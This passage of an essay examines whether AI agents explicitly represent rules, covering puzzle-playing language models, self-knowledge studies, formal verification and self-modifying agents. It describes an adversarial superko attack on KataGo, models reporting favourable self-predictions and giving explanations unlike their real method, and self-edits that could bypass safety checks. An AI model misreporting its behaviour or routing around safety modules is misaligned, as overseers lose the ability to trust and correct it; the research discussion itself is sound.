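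Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no rings. It exploits the *superko* rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. The attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones where the rule then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo with 512 visits per move. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks which moves the rule forbids. KataGo therefore had the information that a move was illegal when its turn came, but it didn't account for the rule earlier, when it gave the stones away.

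## Language models that can state the rules of a game

Because a language model can answer questions about a rule in words, researchers can measure separately whether it states the rule correctly and whether it acts on it. KataGo can't explain in words how it judges whether a ring of stones is safe, so researchers had to infer its weakness from the games it lost.

### Giving an agent the rules

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 114 levels of six puzzle games. The agent sees screenshots and plays by clicking and dragging. Its only instruction is to complete a certain game at a certain difficulty within an hour, and it isn't told the rules. There are 16 of these objectives, and most consist of several levels.

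In one of the games, Bolt Unscrew, the player removes boards by moving their screws into empty holes. A move that doesn't free a board uses up a hole, and once no hole is left, the level is lost. The game doesn't report the loss, and later moves stop working.

A human player solved all 16 objectives. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 15 and failed only the hard version of Bolt Unscrew, which no model completed. Other models did much worse, perhaps because they hadn't worked out the rules. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran an older model, GPT-5.6-Sol, on every objective with and without a card that listed the game's legal moves and constraints but gave no solutions. They quizzed the model on the rules five times per session, in a separate exchange so that its answers couldn't affect its play. In half the conditions, an ordinary program handled the menus and the model made only the puzzle moves.

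| Condition | Rules stated correctly, first quiz | Rules stated correctly, last quiz | Levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Card | 77% | 88% | 60% |
| No card, program handles menus | 16% | 52% | 63% |
| Card, program handles menus | 86% | 81% | 65% |

Without the menu program, the card doubled the share of rules that the agent could state at the end, but raised level completion by only ten percentage points. The agent got a perfect score on the final quiz in sixteen sessions, but still left levels unsolved in seven of them.

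Each row of the table averages one session per objective, so luck may account for some of the difference in completion. With the menu program, the card added only three points. In a follow-up on six objectives with GPT-5.6-Sol and two related models, Terra and Luna, the card added about nine points on average, but its effect varied widely. The agents without a card discovered some of the rules during play, which limits how much difference a card could make.

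Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing knowing what one move does from predicting how a series of moves will affect the player's later options. The rules of Bolt Unscrew imply that filling the last hole without freeing a board loses the level. In Dennett's scheme, an agent that has the rules represents this consequence implicitly, but the agent still has to work it out before moving. In a separate set of attempts at Bolt Unscrew, agents made 73 moves with one free hole left, and 55 of those moves lost the level at once.

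This account may not explain every mistake. In 28 of the 55 fatal moves, the agent's stated reason was that the move would release a board. Checking this requires considering only one move, so these agents seem to have made a simpler error as well. However, the researchers classified the reasons by searching for words such as "releasing", and some agents may have meant a release several moves later.

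Results from agents that could write and run code give the account some support. These agents can copy the board into a program and use the rules as premises for a search. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 88% of objectives with code, up from 71% without it. But only six of the ten models tested this way improved, and the settings with and without code also differed in how the agents used their tools.

### Blaming the mouse

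The agents were also bad at working out why they had failed. Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6-Sol in 24 Bolt Unscrew positions that were already lost. It attributed the rejected moves to missed clicks in 16 of these runs and got back to a playable board in only 8. When the researchers told it in one sentence that the position could not be completed by normal play, it recovered in 23. Even then, it usually reached another dead end within five minutes.

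In another test, the agent wrote a summary of its failed attempt before it tried again. In all 24 summaries, it blamed the clicks or a lack of information, and it never mentioned that the holes had run out. In several cases the agent had seen the full holes, though its record often stopped before the final position.

Like the delivery robot with a camera, GPT-5.6-Sol noticed that something had gone wrong but usually didn't question the assumption behind its plan. One sentence was enough to make it doubt that the level was still solvable, so it was able to question the assumption, which the robot couldn't do.

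On one hard level, the human and GPT-6-Astra both began by filling all four free holes. The human then changed the opening moves and cleared the level on the third attempt. Astra, which could run code, reached the same kind of dead end in its first five attempts and cleared the level on the eighth. The human seems to have learned more from the first failure, although this compares only one person with one model.

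### An agent that writes its own rulebook

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent called CEL that writes down the rules of a game as it learns them. CEL uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and starts out with only a list of available actions. It played three simple games:

- Minesweeper on a five-by-five grid with three mines
- Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes
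- Sokoban with a single box

Every five games, CEL revises its rulebook after reading a record of its play. It also writes a playbook of strategic advice, such as avoiding edge cells early in Minesweeper. During a game, it uses the rulebook to predict in words what each action would do, and picks the action with the best predicted result.

CEL is similar to the rulebook program for noughts and crosses. Its rulebook meets all three conditions for explicit representation because it exists while CEL plays, serves as a premise for CEL's predictions, and changes in response to evidence.

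CEL's success rate in Minesweeper reached 54%, compared with 26% for the same language model playing with the true rules. Reinforcement learning also adjusted CEL's weights as it played, but not the comparison model's, so these results don't show that a rulebook the agent has written is better than a correct one. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that had the true rules and the same training.

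Wang and colleagues tested the rulebook's effect more directly by comparing three versions of CEL in Minesweeper. The version without a rulebook hardly improved. The version that wrote its rulebook once and never revised it improved at first and then got worse. Only the version that kept revising its rulebook continued to improve. This is good evidence that the rulebook helped CEL learn Minesweeper, the only game on which the researchers ran this test.

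CEL was also trained on Frozen Lake and then tested on Minesweeper with its weights frozen. It won 47% of its games, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Anything it learned about Minesweeper during the test had to be in its rulebook and playbook. However, training on Frozen Lake may also have improved its general reasoning, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the text.

A rulebook can help even if part of it is wrong. The Minesweeper rulebook that Wang and colleagues print includes two conditions for winning. The first, that the player has revealed all the safe cells, is correct. The second, that no unrevealed cells remain, cannot be met because three cells contain mines and revealing a mine loses the game. In a printed example of its play, CEL correctly treats a board as won when only the mines are unrevealed. If it had the same rulebook at the time, it did not apply the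 second condition.

The rulebook seems to have made more difference to CEL than the card did to GPT-5.6-Sol. One likely reason is that Minesweeper mostly requires deductions about the present board, so predicting one move ahead is often enough, whereas a player who looks only one move ahead in Bolt Unscrew does badly. CEL was also trained to use its rulebook, while GPT-5.6-Sol was only given a card.

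### Habits that a model can describe

The opposite gap occurs when a model acts on a rule that it can't state. Betley and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap by training language models on examples that showed a habit but never described it, and then asking the models about themselves. The models could often describe the habit. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

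Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on openly available models.

| Habit | Question about it | Answers that described the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing gambles over certain rewards | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is your code secure or insecure? | 82–85% |
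| Getting someone to say a secret word | Which word do you want the user to say? | 56–72% |

The last habit came from a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a target word, such as "ring", without saying it first.

Bozoukov and colleagues then tried to produce these self-descriptions without retraining the whole model. They searched for a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, that made the model produce the same outputs as the training examples. The model with this vector also described the habit about as often as the trained model did. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and adding one rarely led the model to report the other habit.

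This suggests that a push towards risk could affect both the choice between two lotteries and the choice between the words "risk" and "safety", so the model could describe its habit accurately without examining any of its choices. It might still be unable to use that description as a premise, for instance to conclude that somebody more cautious should handle the money. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different situations instead of having a general awareness of themselves.

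### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behavior. A larger study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026), had much less encouraging results. It tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, on nine evaluations of behavior. One evaluation measured, for each of many school and university subjects, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Each model then had to predict its own rates.

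Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They also made predictions that didn't require the model to know anything about itself.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
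| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions improved the models' predictions, but asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. Given only a description of the situation, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when a high rate would be harmful. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, plus a bias in their own favour. They add that their experiments can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know how it behaves from one that deliberately misreports it.

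The two sets of results are compatible, because the questions differ in difficulty. Betley and colleagues trained a strong habit into a model and asked which habit it was. Blandfort and Pawar asked how a tendency varies between dozens of situations, such as whether the model gives in more easily about law than about chemistry. They suggest that such a tendency exists only as a pattern across many answers and isn't present in the model during any single one, so there may be no state for the model to report.

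They also trained each of four models on records of its own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kind of behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so to some extent each model had learned to describe how it had behaved before this training.

### Adding one way and explaining another

Sometimes a model confidently states the wrong rule. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes their finding as two separate pathways, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway gives roughly 92, and the second gives a last digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

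When someone asks the model how it got 95, it generates the explanation that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as schools teach. This method gives the right answer, but the model didn't use it. In Quine's terms, the stated rule fits the model's answers but doesn't guide them.

The mismatch may arise because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it learned to add by getting sums right, but training did not require it to connect the two. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also proposes that a model may reach one answer by several routes at once. For example, a model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure for square roots and match the question to similar problems. An explanation that mentions only one of these routes would be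 incomplete, even if the model did use that route.

Other models may add differently, so what holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku need not hold for all of them:

- Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and proposed that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating it, much like adding hours on a clock.
- *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes can read the carries from the activations of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which is at least what one would expect if that model did something like the schoolbook method.

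Errors can also show which method a model uses. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) argues that language models, which write numbers from left to right, look only one digit ahead for a carry. To write the first digit of 165 + 237, such a model adds 1 and 2 and checks whether the tens will produce a carry. Since 6 + 3 is 9, it finds none and writes 3. But 5 + 7 carries a 1 into the tens, which then carry a 1 into the hundreds, so the answer is 402. Adding from right to left would include both carries. A model that makes this kind of mistake is probably not using that method, even if it describes the method as its own.

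### Following a text or only conforming to it

AI companies now use written rules in training. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason from that text before it answers. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a published "constitution" that describes how they should behave. A model trained in this way can probably recite its rules and may also behave as they require, but this doesn't establish that it behaves well because of the rules.

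An experimenter could find out by changing a rule, which is Davies's test of revision. Suppose a company trains a shop assistant on a policy that allows refunds within 30 days, and later shortens the limit to 14 days. If the assistant works from the text, learning the new sentence should change its decisions about every product. If it only picked up a habit from examples, the company may have to correct it product by product.

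Passing this test would show that the assistant uses the rule, but not that it is committed to the rule, which matters more to philosophers who write about responsibility. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from adhering to it. A tram on rails never drives on the wrong side of the road, but it has no commitment to the rules of the road. A driver who runs a red light by mistake, admits it and takes more care afterwards is committed to those rules, even though she broke one. Fleig-Goldstein takes this account of commitment from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a committed person must be ready to criticise herself, or accept criticism, and try to do better.

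He also cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière's complaint that current training produces only "shallow alignment". Millière thinks this training reinforces habits such as refusing certain requests, but doesn't enable a model to reason about conflicts between norms. An attacker can therefore exploit a case in which honesty and harmlessness conflict. Deliberative alignment addresses part of this complaint by training the model to reason about the policy. How much it helps depends on whether the written reasoning produces the answer, and Claude's account of addition is a reason not to assume that it does.

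Fleig-Goldstein doesn't think anyone will soon be able to read commitments from a model's internal states, because attempts to find beliefs with probes have failed on changes as simple as negating a sentence. He proposes testing behavior instead. On his test, an agent is committed to a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change, switching strategies where necessary. The harder it is to make the agent give up the goal, the stronger its commitment. He compares this to three vegans, one who eats meat if nothing else is available, one who eats it only if she is starving on a desert island, and one who never eats it.

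Commitments can't always be ranked this way. Suppose model A breaks a rule only after long persuasion, while model B breaks it after long persuasion and also when it is short of time. On this account, A has the stronger commitment, because B breaks the rule whenever A would and also under time pressure. But if A broke the rule only after long persuasion and B only when short of time, neither would be more committed than the other.

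This definition of commitment seems too broad. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system with this capacity for winning at chess has a normative commitment to winning. A chess engine that adjusted its search perfectly to any time limit would qualify, but it wouldn't endorse winning, because it never considers whether it ought to win and couldn't accept criticism for losing.

The test is still useful for a model trained on written rules, because it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. The company could put the shop assistant under time pressure, or have a customer plead with it, and check whether it keeps to the 14-day limit. An assistant that had learned the policy only as something to say might quote the new rule correctly but still approve a refund on day 20.

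## Verifying an agent whose assumptions are not written down

A shop assistant that has handled a thousand refunds correctly may still approve the wrong one tomorrow. More tests make this less likely but can't rule it out, because the company can try only some of the situations the assistant will meet. Verification can cover all of them at once, but only on a stated condition. Its results have the form:

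*In every environment that meets assumption A, the agent has property P.*

At an automatic level crossing, a barrier closes the road when a train is coming. P is "the barrier is down whenever a train is on the crossing". A sensor 600 metres up the line triggers the barrier, which takes 8 seconds to come down. A train travelling at 30 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover the 600 metres, so the barrier is down 12 seconds before the train arrives. A train travelling at 100 metres per second would arrive after 6 seconds, while the barrier was still moving. An engineer can therefore prove P only if A includes a speed limit, and any limit below 75 metres per second will do.

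The controller contains no figure for train speed. The engineer has to write one down, because the claim is false without it. She also has to choose an A that is likely to hold. If A were "no trains run on this line", she could prove P for a barrier that never moves.

The verifier must always state A. Whether the agent must also represent A depends on its task. A controller that only operates the barrier can rely on A without representing it, but one that must also detect that A has failed, modify itself or build a successor may need to represent it.

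### Reading an agent's rules

Some programming languages let an engineer write an agent as a set of beliefs, goals and plans (a *belief-desire-intention* agent). Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues verify these agents by *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and tests a property in each one. Their checker, described in *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages* (2012), runs the agent's own program instead of a simplified model of it.

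Suppose such an agent works as the keeper of the level crossing. It has three beliefs, each of which may be true or false: that a train is approaching, that the barrier is down, and that a car is on the crossing. At each step it follows the first rule on this list whose condition it believes:

1. If a train is approaching and the barrier is up, lower the barrier.
2. If a train is approaching and a car is on the crossing, signal the train to stop.
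3. If no train is approaching and the barrier is down, raise the barrier.

The engineer wants to show that *the keeper never lowers the barrier while it believes a car is on the crossing*. The keeper's three beliefs have eight possible combinations, and the checker finds one in which the property fails. If a train is approaching, the barrier is up and a car is on the crossing, the keeper follows rule 1 and traps the car. With rules 1 and 2 swapped, the property holds in all eight.

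The keeper's choice depends only on its present beliefs, so checking the eight combinations of beliefs covers every possible history, however long the keeper runs and whatever its sensors report. Each further yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, so a checker can run out of time or memory on an agent with many beliefs.

The verified property concerns only what the keeper believes, so it still holds if the camera misses a car and the keeper lowers the barrier onto it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this restriction in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013). An engineer can prove that a robot never chooses an action it believes to be harmful, but nobody can prove what the robot will bring about in the real world. To get a result about real cars, the engineer must also assume that the keeper believes a car is on the crossing whenever one is.

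The engineer can easily read the keeper's rules, but that doesn't mean the keeper represents them in the sense that Cummins's conditions require. An interpreter reads and runs the rules, and the keeper can't use them as premises. People can sometimes inspect an agent's design even when the agent can't.

### What a single bit can carry

In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked out how to prove things about machines that store no sentences at all. They were at SRI International, the institute where Nilsson and Fikes had built STRIPS. In their theory of *situated automata*, what a machine's state means depends on how that state is correlated with the world:

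*A state carries the information that φ if φ is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in that state.*

The assumption A enters through the word "possible", because the designer counts only situations that are consistent with it.

Suppose the level crossing has a second sensor just beyond the road. The controller stores one bit, *m*. A signal from the entry sensor sets *m* to 1, a signal from the exit sensor sets it to 0, and the barrier stays down as long as *m* is 1. The designer wants to prove that when *m* is 0, there is no train between the sensors. She assumes that

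- the track is empty and *m* is 0 when someone switches the controller on,
- trains run in one direction and never reverse,
- each sensor sends a signal exactly when a train passes it, and
- there is never more than one train between the sensors.

The proof steps through the machine's history. At the start, *m* is 0 and the track is empty. This can change only when a train passes the entry sensor, which sets *m* to 1. *m* returns to 0 only when a train passes the exit sensor. That train must be the one that entered, and no other train is between the sensors, so the track is empty again. *m* therefore correctly shows whether the track is occupied after every signal, and so at all times.

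Now suppose the railway changes its timetable and the last assumption fails:

| Event | *m* | Trains between the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Controller starts | 0 | 0 |
| Train 1 passes the entry sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Train 2 passes the entry sensor | 1 | 2 |
| Train 1 passes the exit sensor | 0 | 1 |

The barrier rises in front of train 2. The controller is unchanged, but *m* = 0 no longer carries the information that the track is empty, because *m* can now be 0 while a train is coming. The designer could replace the bit with a counter that adds one for each entry and subtracts one for each exit, and then drop the last assumption from her proof.

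Rosenschein and Kaelbling's designer reasons in sentences about trains and sensors, but the finished machine doesn't have to contain those sentences. The proof about this simple machine is also more directly about the world than the proof about the keeper, because it concerns trains and not beliefs about trains. An engineer could use the same kind of argument, which would need the same assumptions about sensors, to show that the keeper's beliefs are true, so the difference isn't a weakness of belief-desire-intention agents in general.

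Neither method lets the verifier find A just by looking at the agent, and neither does the procedure that extracts a world model from an agent's choices.

### Noticing that an assumption has failed

The controller can detect the second train without representing any assumption about trains. If the entry sensor sends a signal while *m* is already 1, either two trains are between the sensors or a sensor is faulty. The engineer can add a circuit that keeps the barrier down and sounds an alarm when this happens. She worked out what a failure of A would look like, and the controller only executes the resulting rule.

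Such a controller can respond only as its engineer chose. Even after a month of alarms, it can't infer that the timetable has changed or that it now needs to count trains. To do either, it would need the claim "there is never more than one train between the sensors" in a form it could reason from and treat as possibly false, like the checking program's claim about the rulebook.

An agent can't check even an explicit claim if it observes nothing relevant to it. With one entry sensor, the controller can't measure how fast a train is approaching. It could store the sentence "no train exceeds 75 metres per second" and still have no reason to doubt it when a faster train passed. A second sensor 50 metres further on would help more than the sentence, because the controller could calculate the train's speed from the time between the two signals.

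### When the agent can change itself

Suppose drivers complain that the barrier closes too early, so the engineer lets the controller adjust its own timing. All the trains so far have travelled at 20 metres per second and taken 30 seconds to arrive. The controller therefore waits 20 seconds before it starts to lower the barrier. Lowering takes 8 seconds, so the barrier is down 2 seconds before the train arrives. One day a train comes at 30 metres per second and arrives after 20 seconds, just as the barrier starts to move.

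The original proof covered this train, but only with the old timing. The controller had no access to the assumption behind the proof. It had only its records, which happened to include only slow trains.

The engineer could prevent this with a separate checker that rejects unsafe changes. If trains never exceed 30 metres per second, the longest safe delay is 20 − 8 = 12 seconds, so the checker needs only the rule "reject any delay above 12 seconds". Neither the controller nor the checker then represents A. But if the railway raises the speed limit to 40 metres per second, a train can arrive in 15 seconds, and the longest safe delay falls to 7 seconds. The checker will still approve delays between 7 and 12 seconds, which are now dangerous. If it had the speed limit as a premise, it could recalculate its rule.

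For self-modification, the agent, a separate program or an engineer therefore has to apply A to each change. A fixed rule is less likely to cover the changes if they are more varied.

### Every route to the motor

Finding a safety rule inside a system doesn't show that the system obeys it. Even if the crossing's checker is flawless, a maintenance switch may bypass it and run straight to the barrier's motor. The engineer has to trace every wire to the motor and show that each one passes through the checker first. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder stated a similar principle for computer security, which they called *complete mediation*. It requires a system to check every access to every protected object.

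The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper must also meet this requirement. To approve a successor, the builder must show that the successor sends no command to its motors until it has proved that the action achieves the goal. A good proof checker isn't enough, because a second routine that sent commands to the motors without consulting the checker would invalidate the rest of the argument.

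This is harder to show for a trained network. In Othello-GPT, for example, information about earlier moves reached the later layers by several routes, so a change to the internal board in one layer didn't always last. A researcher who finds a state for a rule and shows that it affects the output has found one route to the output, but there may be others that don't pass through that state.

In a system with separate parts, checking how the parts are connected can be much easier than checking the parts themselves. If only one component has a wire to the motor, the engineer can verify that component and ignore how the rest of the system reaches its decisions.

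### Rice's theorem

No program can verify every other program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that for any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose an engineer had a checker that could take any controller program and determine whether it ever raises the barrier in front of a train. She could then choose any computation X and write this controller:

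1. Keep the barrier down and run X.
2. If X ever finishes, raise the barrier when the next train approaches.

Suppose a controller is dangerous if and only if a computation X finishes. A checker that could tell whether any such controller is dangerous could also tell whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every computation.

Rice's theorem applies to the class of all programs, but a designer can choose a controller from a narrower class that is easier to verify. For example, they can make every loop repeat a fixed number of times, or use a programming language in which every program is sure to finish. The keeper was easy to verify because its designer limited it to eight combinations of beliefs.

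An analyser may prove that a program has a given property, find a counterexample, or return "unsure". Many analysers simplify the program by grouping its states, and they allow a transition between two groups if some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. The simplified program keeps every real transition but adds some that could never happen. A proof about it therefore still holds for the real program, but the analyser may fail to prove some things that are true.

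For the level crossing, an analyser that works in steps of 8 seconds might put all trains within 600 metres into a single group called "approaching". Some of these trains are 10 metres away, so the analyser can't rule out one reaching the crossing in the next step, before the barrier is down, and it returns "unsure". If the engineer splits the group into trains more than 240 metres away and the rest, the analyser succeeds. Every train is in the far group when the barrier starts to move, and at 30 metres per second a train in that group can't reach the crossing in 8 seconds.

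An engineer who gets the answer "unsure" can change the analysis, as here, or the design. The drawback is that she rejects some safe controllers.

### Checking each change or trusting the process

In 2013 researchers argued over whether methods like these would be enough for an AI system that rewrites itself. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested in *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013) that people who knew where to look could easily make a lot of theoretical progress, and that much of MIRI's own work was an example. In the comments Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had written a paper on verification, objected that MIRI had misjudged the importance of Löb's theorem. He pointed out that people predict their own behavior reasonably well without running into the theorem, and that program analysts routinely prove facts about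 programs even though the general problem is undecidable.

Steinhardt sketched an alternative in which an agent replaces the routine that chooses its actions only if the replacement comes with a proof that the change is safe. The agent is free to pick a replacement that is easy to analyse, for instance by grouping the states of the world into finitely many pieces. It would miss safe changes that it couldn't prove safe, but Steinhardt didn't think this was much of a restriction.

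Benja Fallenstein replied. She worked on mathematical models of human and animal behavior at Bristol University and had attended two of MIRI's workshops, according to MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Her answer was that requiring a proof for each change is exactly where MIRI's work starts, and that the difficulty has nothing to do with undecidability. Her argument can be set out like this:

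1. Steinhardt considers his agent safe because it accepts only changes that it has proved safe, and a change that has been proved safe is safe.
2. That is good reasoning, and the people who build the agent can use it.
3. In a long series of rewrites, nobody at the start can examine the millionth agent in detail, since a much cleverer agent will have designed it on principles that the builders don't understand.
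4. So the builders need a general argument: each agent is safe because its predecessor builds only safe agents.
5. The early agents can't understand the millionth one either, so they need the same general argument.
6. By Löb's theorem, an agent that relies on formal proof can't use this argument about successors that share its proof system.

Steinhardt found the case too abstract and wanted concrete examples. Those he knew from his own work and his colleagues' supported the opposite conclusion. Fallenstein said that she could offer toy models, but not a real self-rewriting AI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody could write such an AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* similarly concedes that the agents in the 2013 paper are very far from how a realistic AI would work, but argues that anyone who can't solve even these simple problems must also be very far from building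 a stable self-modifying AI.

Paul Christiano took a position between them. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of Christiano's result on probability and logic. But he pointed out that nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and the fact that people reason this way doesn't explain how they do it.

Fallenstein and Steinhardt ultimately disagreed about how much confidence a self-modifying agent needs. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a detailed computer simulation of his own brain that tried to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. She expected it either to fail or to conclude that ordinary reasoning wasn't reliable enough for so many changes. Arithmetic supports her view, since a 99% chance that a billion changes all go well requires each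 one to have only about a one in a hundred billion chance of failure. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he expected some form of reasoning closer to human reasoning than to logic to be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely.

Her arithmetic assumes that the changes can fail independently and that nobody can undo a mistake. An agent that made its changes in small batches, with an unmodified copy ready to take over, could tolerate a much higher error rate. These precautions wouldn't help with a mistake that also affected the agent's judgement of whether something had gone wrong.

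### The cake robot

Another commenter in the same discussion proposed a test case. An AI controls a robotic arm inside a box that also contains tools and ingredients for making cakes, and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that has a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. It also vetoes any plan whose effects it can't predict, so it never lets the arm throw a spoon at the wall. The commenter assumes that neither the module nor the hardware has any bugs.

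The cakes aren't very good, so the designers let the AI rewrite its own code. The module must still approve every action, including these edits, but an approved edit could change anything, even the module. The commenter asked whether the puppy was still safe, and whether the module would let the AI replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. Someone answered that the AI would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because the designers hadn't built the module with self-modification in mind.

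That answer seems too pessimistic about some edits. Steinhardt's method handles the sorting routine easily, because an analyser can prove that the old and new routines always give the same output. Engineers also don't need to predict what a new planner will propose, as long as every command to the arm still goes through the module. They need to establish only that the edit doesn't change the module or open another route to the arm. They can often do this quickly by checking which parts of the code can write to which others.

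Steinhardt's method works for changes to the parts that the safety module supervises, but changes to the module itself raise Fallenstein's problem. The current module vetoes whatever it can't predict, so some improvements in baking require a module that predicts better. To approve a new module, the old one has to show that the new one won't approve any plan that presses the button, including plans that neither has evaluated. If both modules work by proof and use the same proof system, Löb's theorem applies, as it does in Fallenstein's case.

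Leaving the module unchanged is also risky once Athena is no longer available. Suppose the module wrongly approves one in a million of the plans that would press the button. That may be good enough for a planner that rarely comes up with such plans. But if a new planner tried ten million of them while looking for better cakes, about ten would get through. The module's reliability depended on a background assumption about the planner, and improving the planner would make that assumption false.

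### Approving a design without predicting its moves

The programmers of Deep Blue ran it against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without knowing which moves it would play. If they could have predicted its moves, they could have played as well as it did. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, points out that they still had good reason to expect strong play. They knew how the program searched through possible continuations, which justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end.

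*Vingean reflection* is Yudkowsky's term for reasoning of this kind. A formal proof about a successor may refer to its actions only in general statements, such as "for every action the successor takes, there is a proof that the action is safe", rather than specific ones, such as "on move 12 it will play knight to f3". Yudkowsky adds that an agent needs to reason the same way about itself whenever it decides to think for another minute. A chess player who understood her own thinking wouldn't spend the extra minute if she expected her further thoughts to aim at losing.

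Deep Blue did not need to represent why its search was a good way to choose moves, because its programmers understood why and they decided whether to run it. Their reasons fell well short of proof, which was acceptable because a mistake would only have lost them a chess match.

If Deep Blue had to approve its own replacement, it would need some of what its programmers understood, such as what the search was for and why high scores tend to go with winning. *seeking collaborators*, a description of a research project on this problem, states precisely what the builder would want to preserve. A set of properties *tiles* if, when both an agent and its successor have them, any modification is guaranteed to leave them in place. An outside verifier who proved that a design's properties tile would need to inspect only the original agent, rather than every descendant. The agent might still have to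 represent the properties, since it decides which modifications to make.

### Separating the rules from the rest

Most current AI systems are much harder to verify than the crossing or the cake robot. In a large neural network, the same weights determine what the system is trying to achieve and what it refuses to do. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues call this the "flattening problem" in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026). They argue that it makes systematic verification intractable because safety checks have to target the whole system at once.

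The proposed GRACE system divides the work among three parts. A *moral module* applies explicit rules to the situation and lists the permissible types of action, such as "protect this patient's data". A *decision-making module*, which can be a language model or almost any other agent, chooses a specific action. A *guard* then checks that this action belongs to a permitted type and blocks it if it doesn't. A human adviser can correct the rules when they give the wrong result.

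Jahn and colleagues use the example of an AI therapist, which they stress is not a recommendation. It starts with two rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's expressed wishes, with the second taking priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The module classifies his location as sensitive data, so the system protects it and does nothing else. The adviser objects that the system should have reported the risk of harm. The module then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the rule about data.

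If the patient also asks the system not to intervene, the rule about harm conflicts with the rule about wishes, and neither has priority. The moral module then permits both courses of action and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. An engineer could have discovered this before any patient wrote such a message, by checking the three possible pairs of rules and finding that one pair has no ranking. A language model that had learned the same habits from examples would have no list of pairs to check.

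The moral module's rules come close to meeting all of Cummins's conditions. They exist while the system runs, the module draws conclusions from them, and it revises them in response to feedback. But the feedback comes from the adviser, so the system relies on the adviser's judgement being good and has no way to check it.

An engineer might be able to prove that GRACE never carries out an action that the guard has rejected. To prove that the system never does anything impermissible, she would also have to assume that the module detects a threat of self-harm when the patient only hints at it, and that the guard can identify an action's type. Identifying a phone call's type may be easy, since the guard can check whether the number belongs to an emergency service. Jahn and colleagues accept that in other cases the check may be probabilistic at best. They had two proof-of-concept implementations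 and were still developing the full system, so its reliability and how much it reduces performance remain to be measured.

If an agent has no explicit module for its rules, developers can try to catch bad decisions by reading what it writes as it reasons. But this text may not describe how the agent reached its decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it added two numbers by carrying the 1, but it had used a different method.

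LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* criticises current systems more radically. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes two sources of goal-directed behavior. *Explicit agency* comes from something engineers built and can see, such as a loop that keeps prompting a model to act until the task is done. *Implicit agency* is goal-directed behavior that nobody designed. LawZero argues that models first pick it up by imitating human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens it by rewarding models for achieving things.

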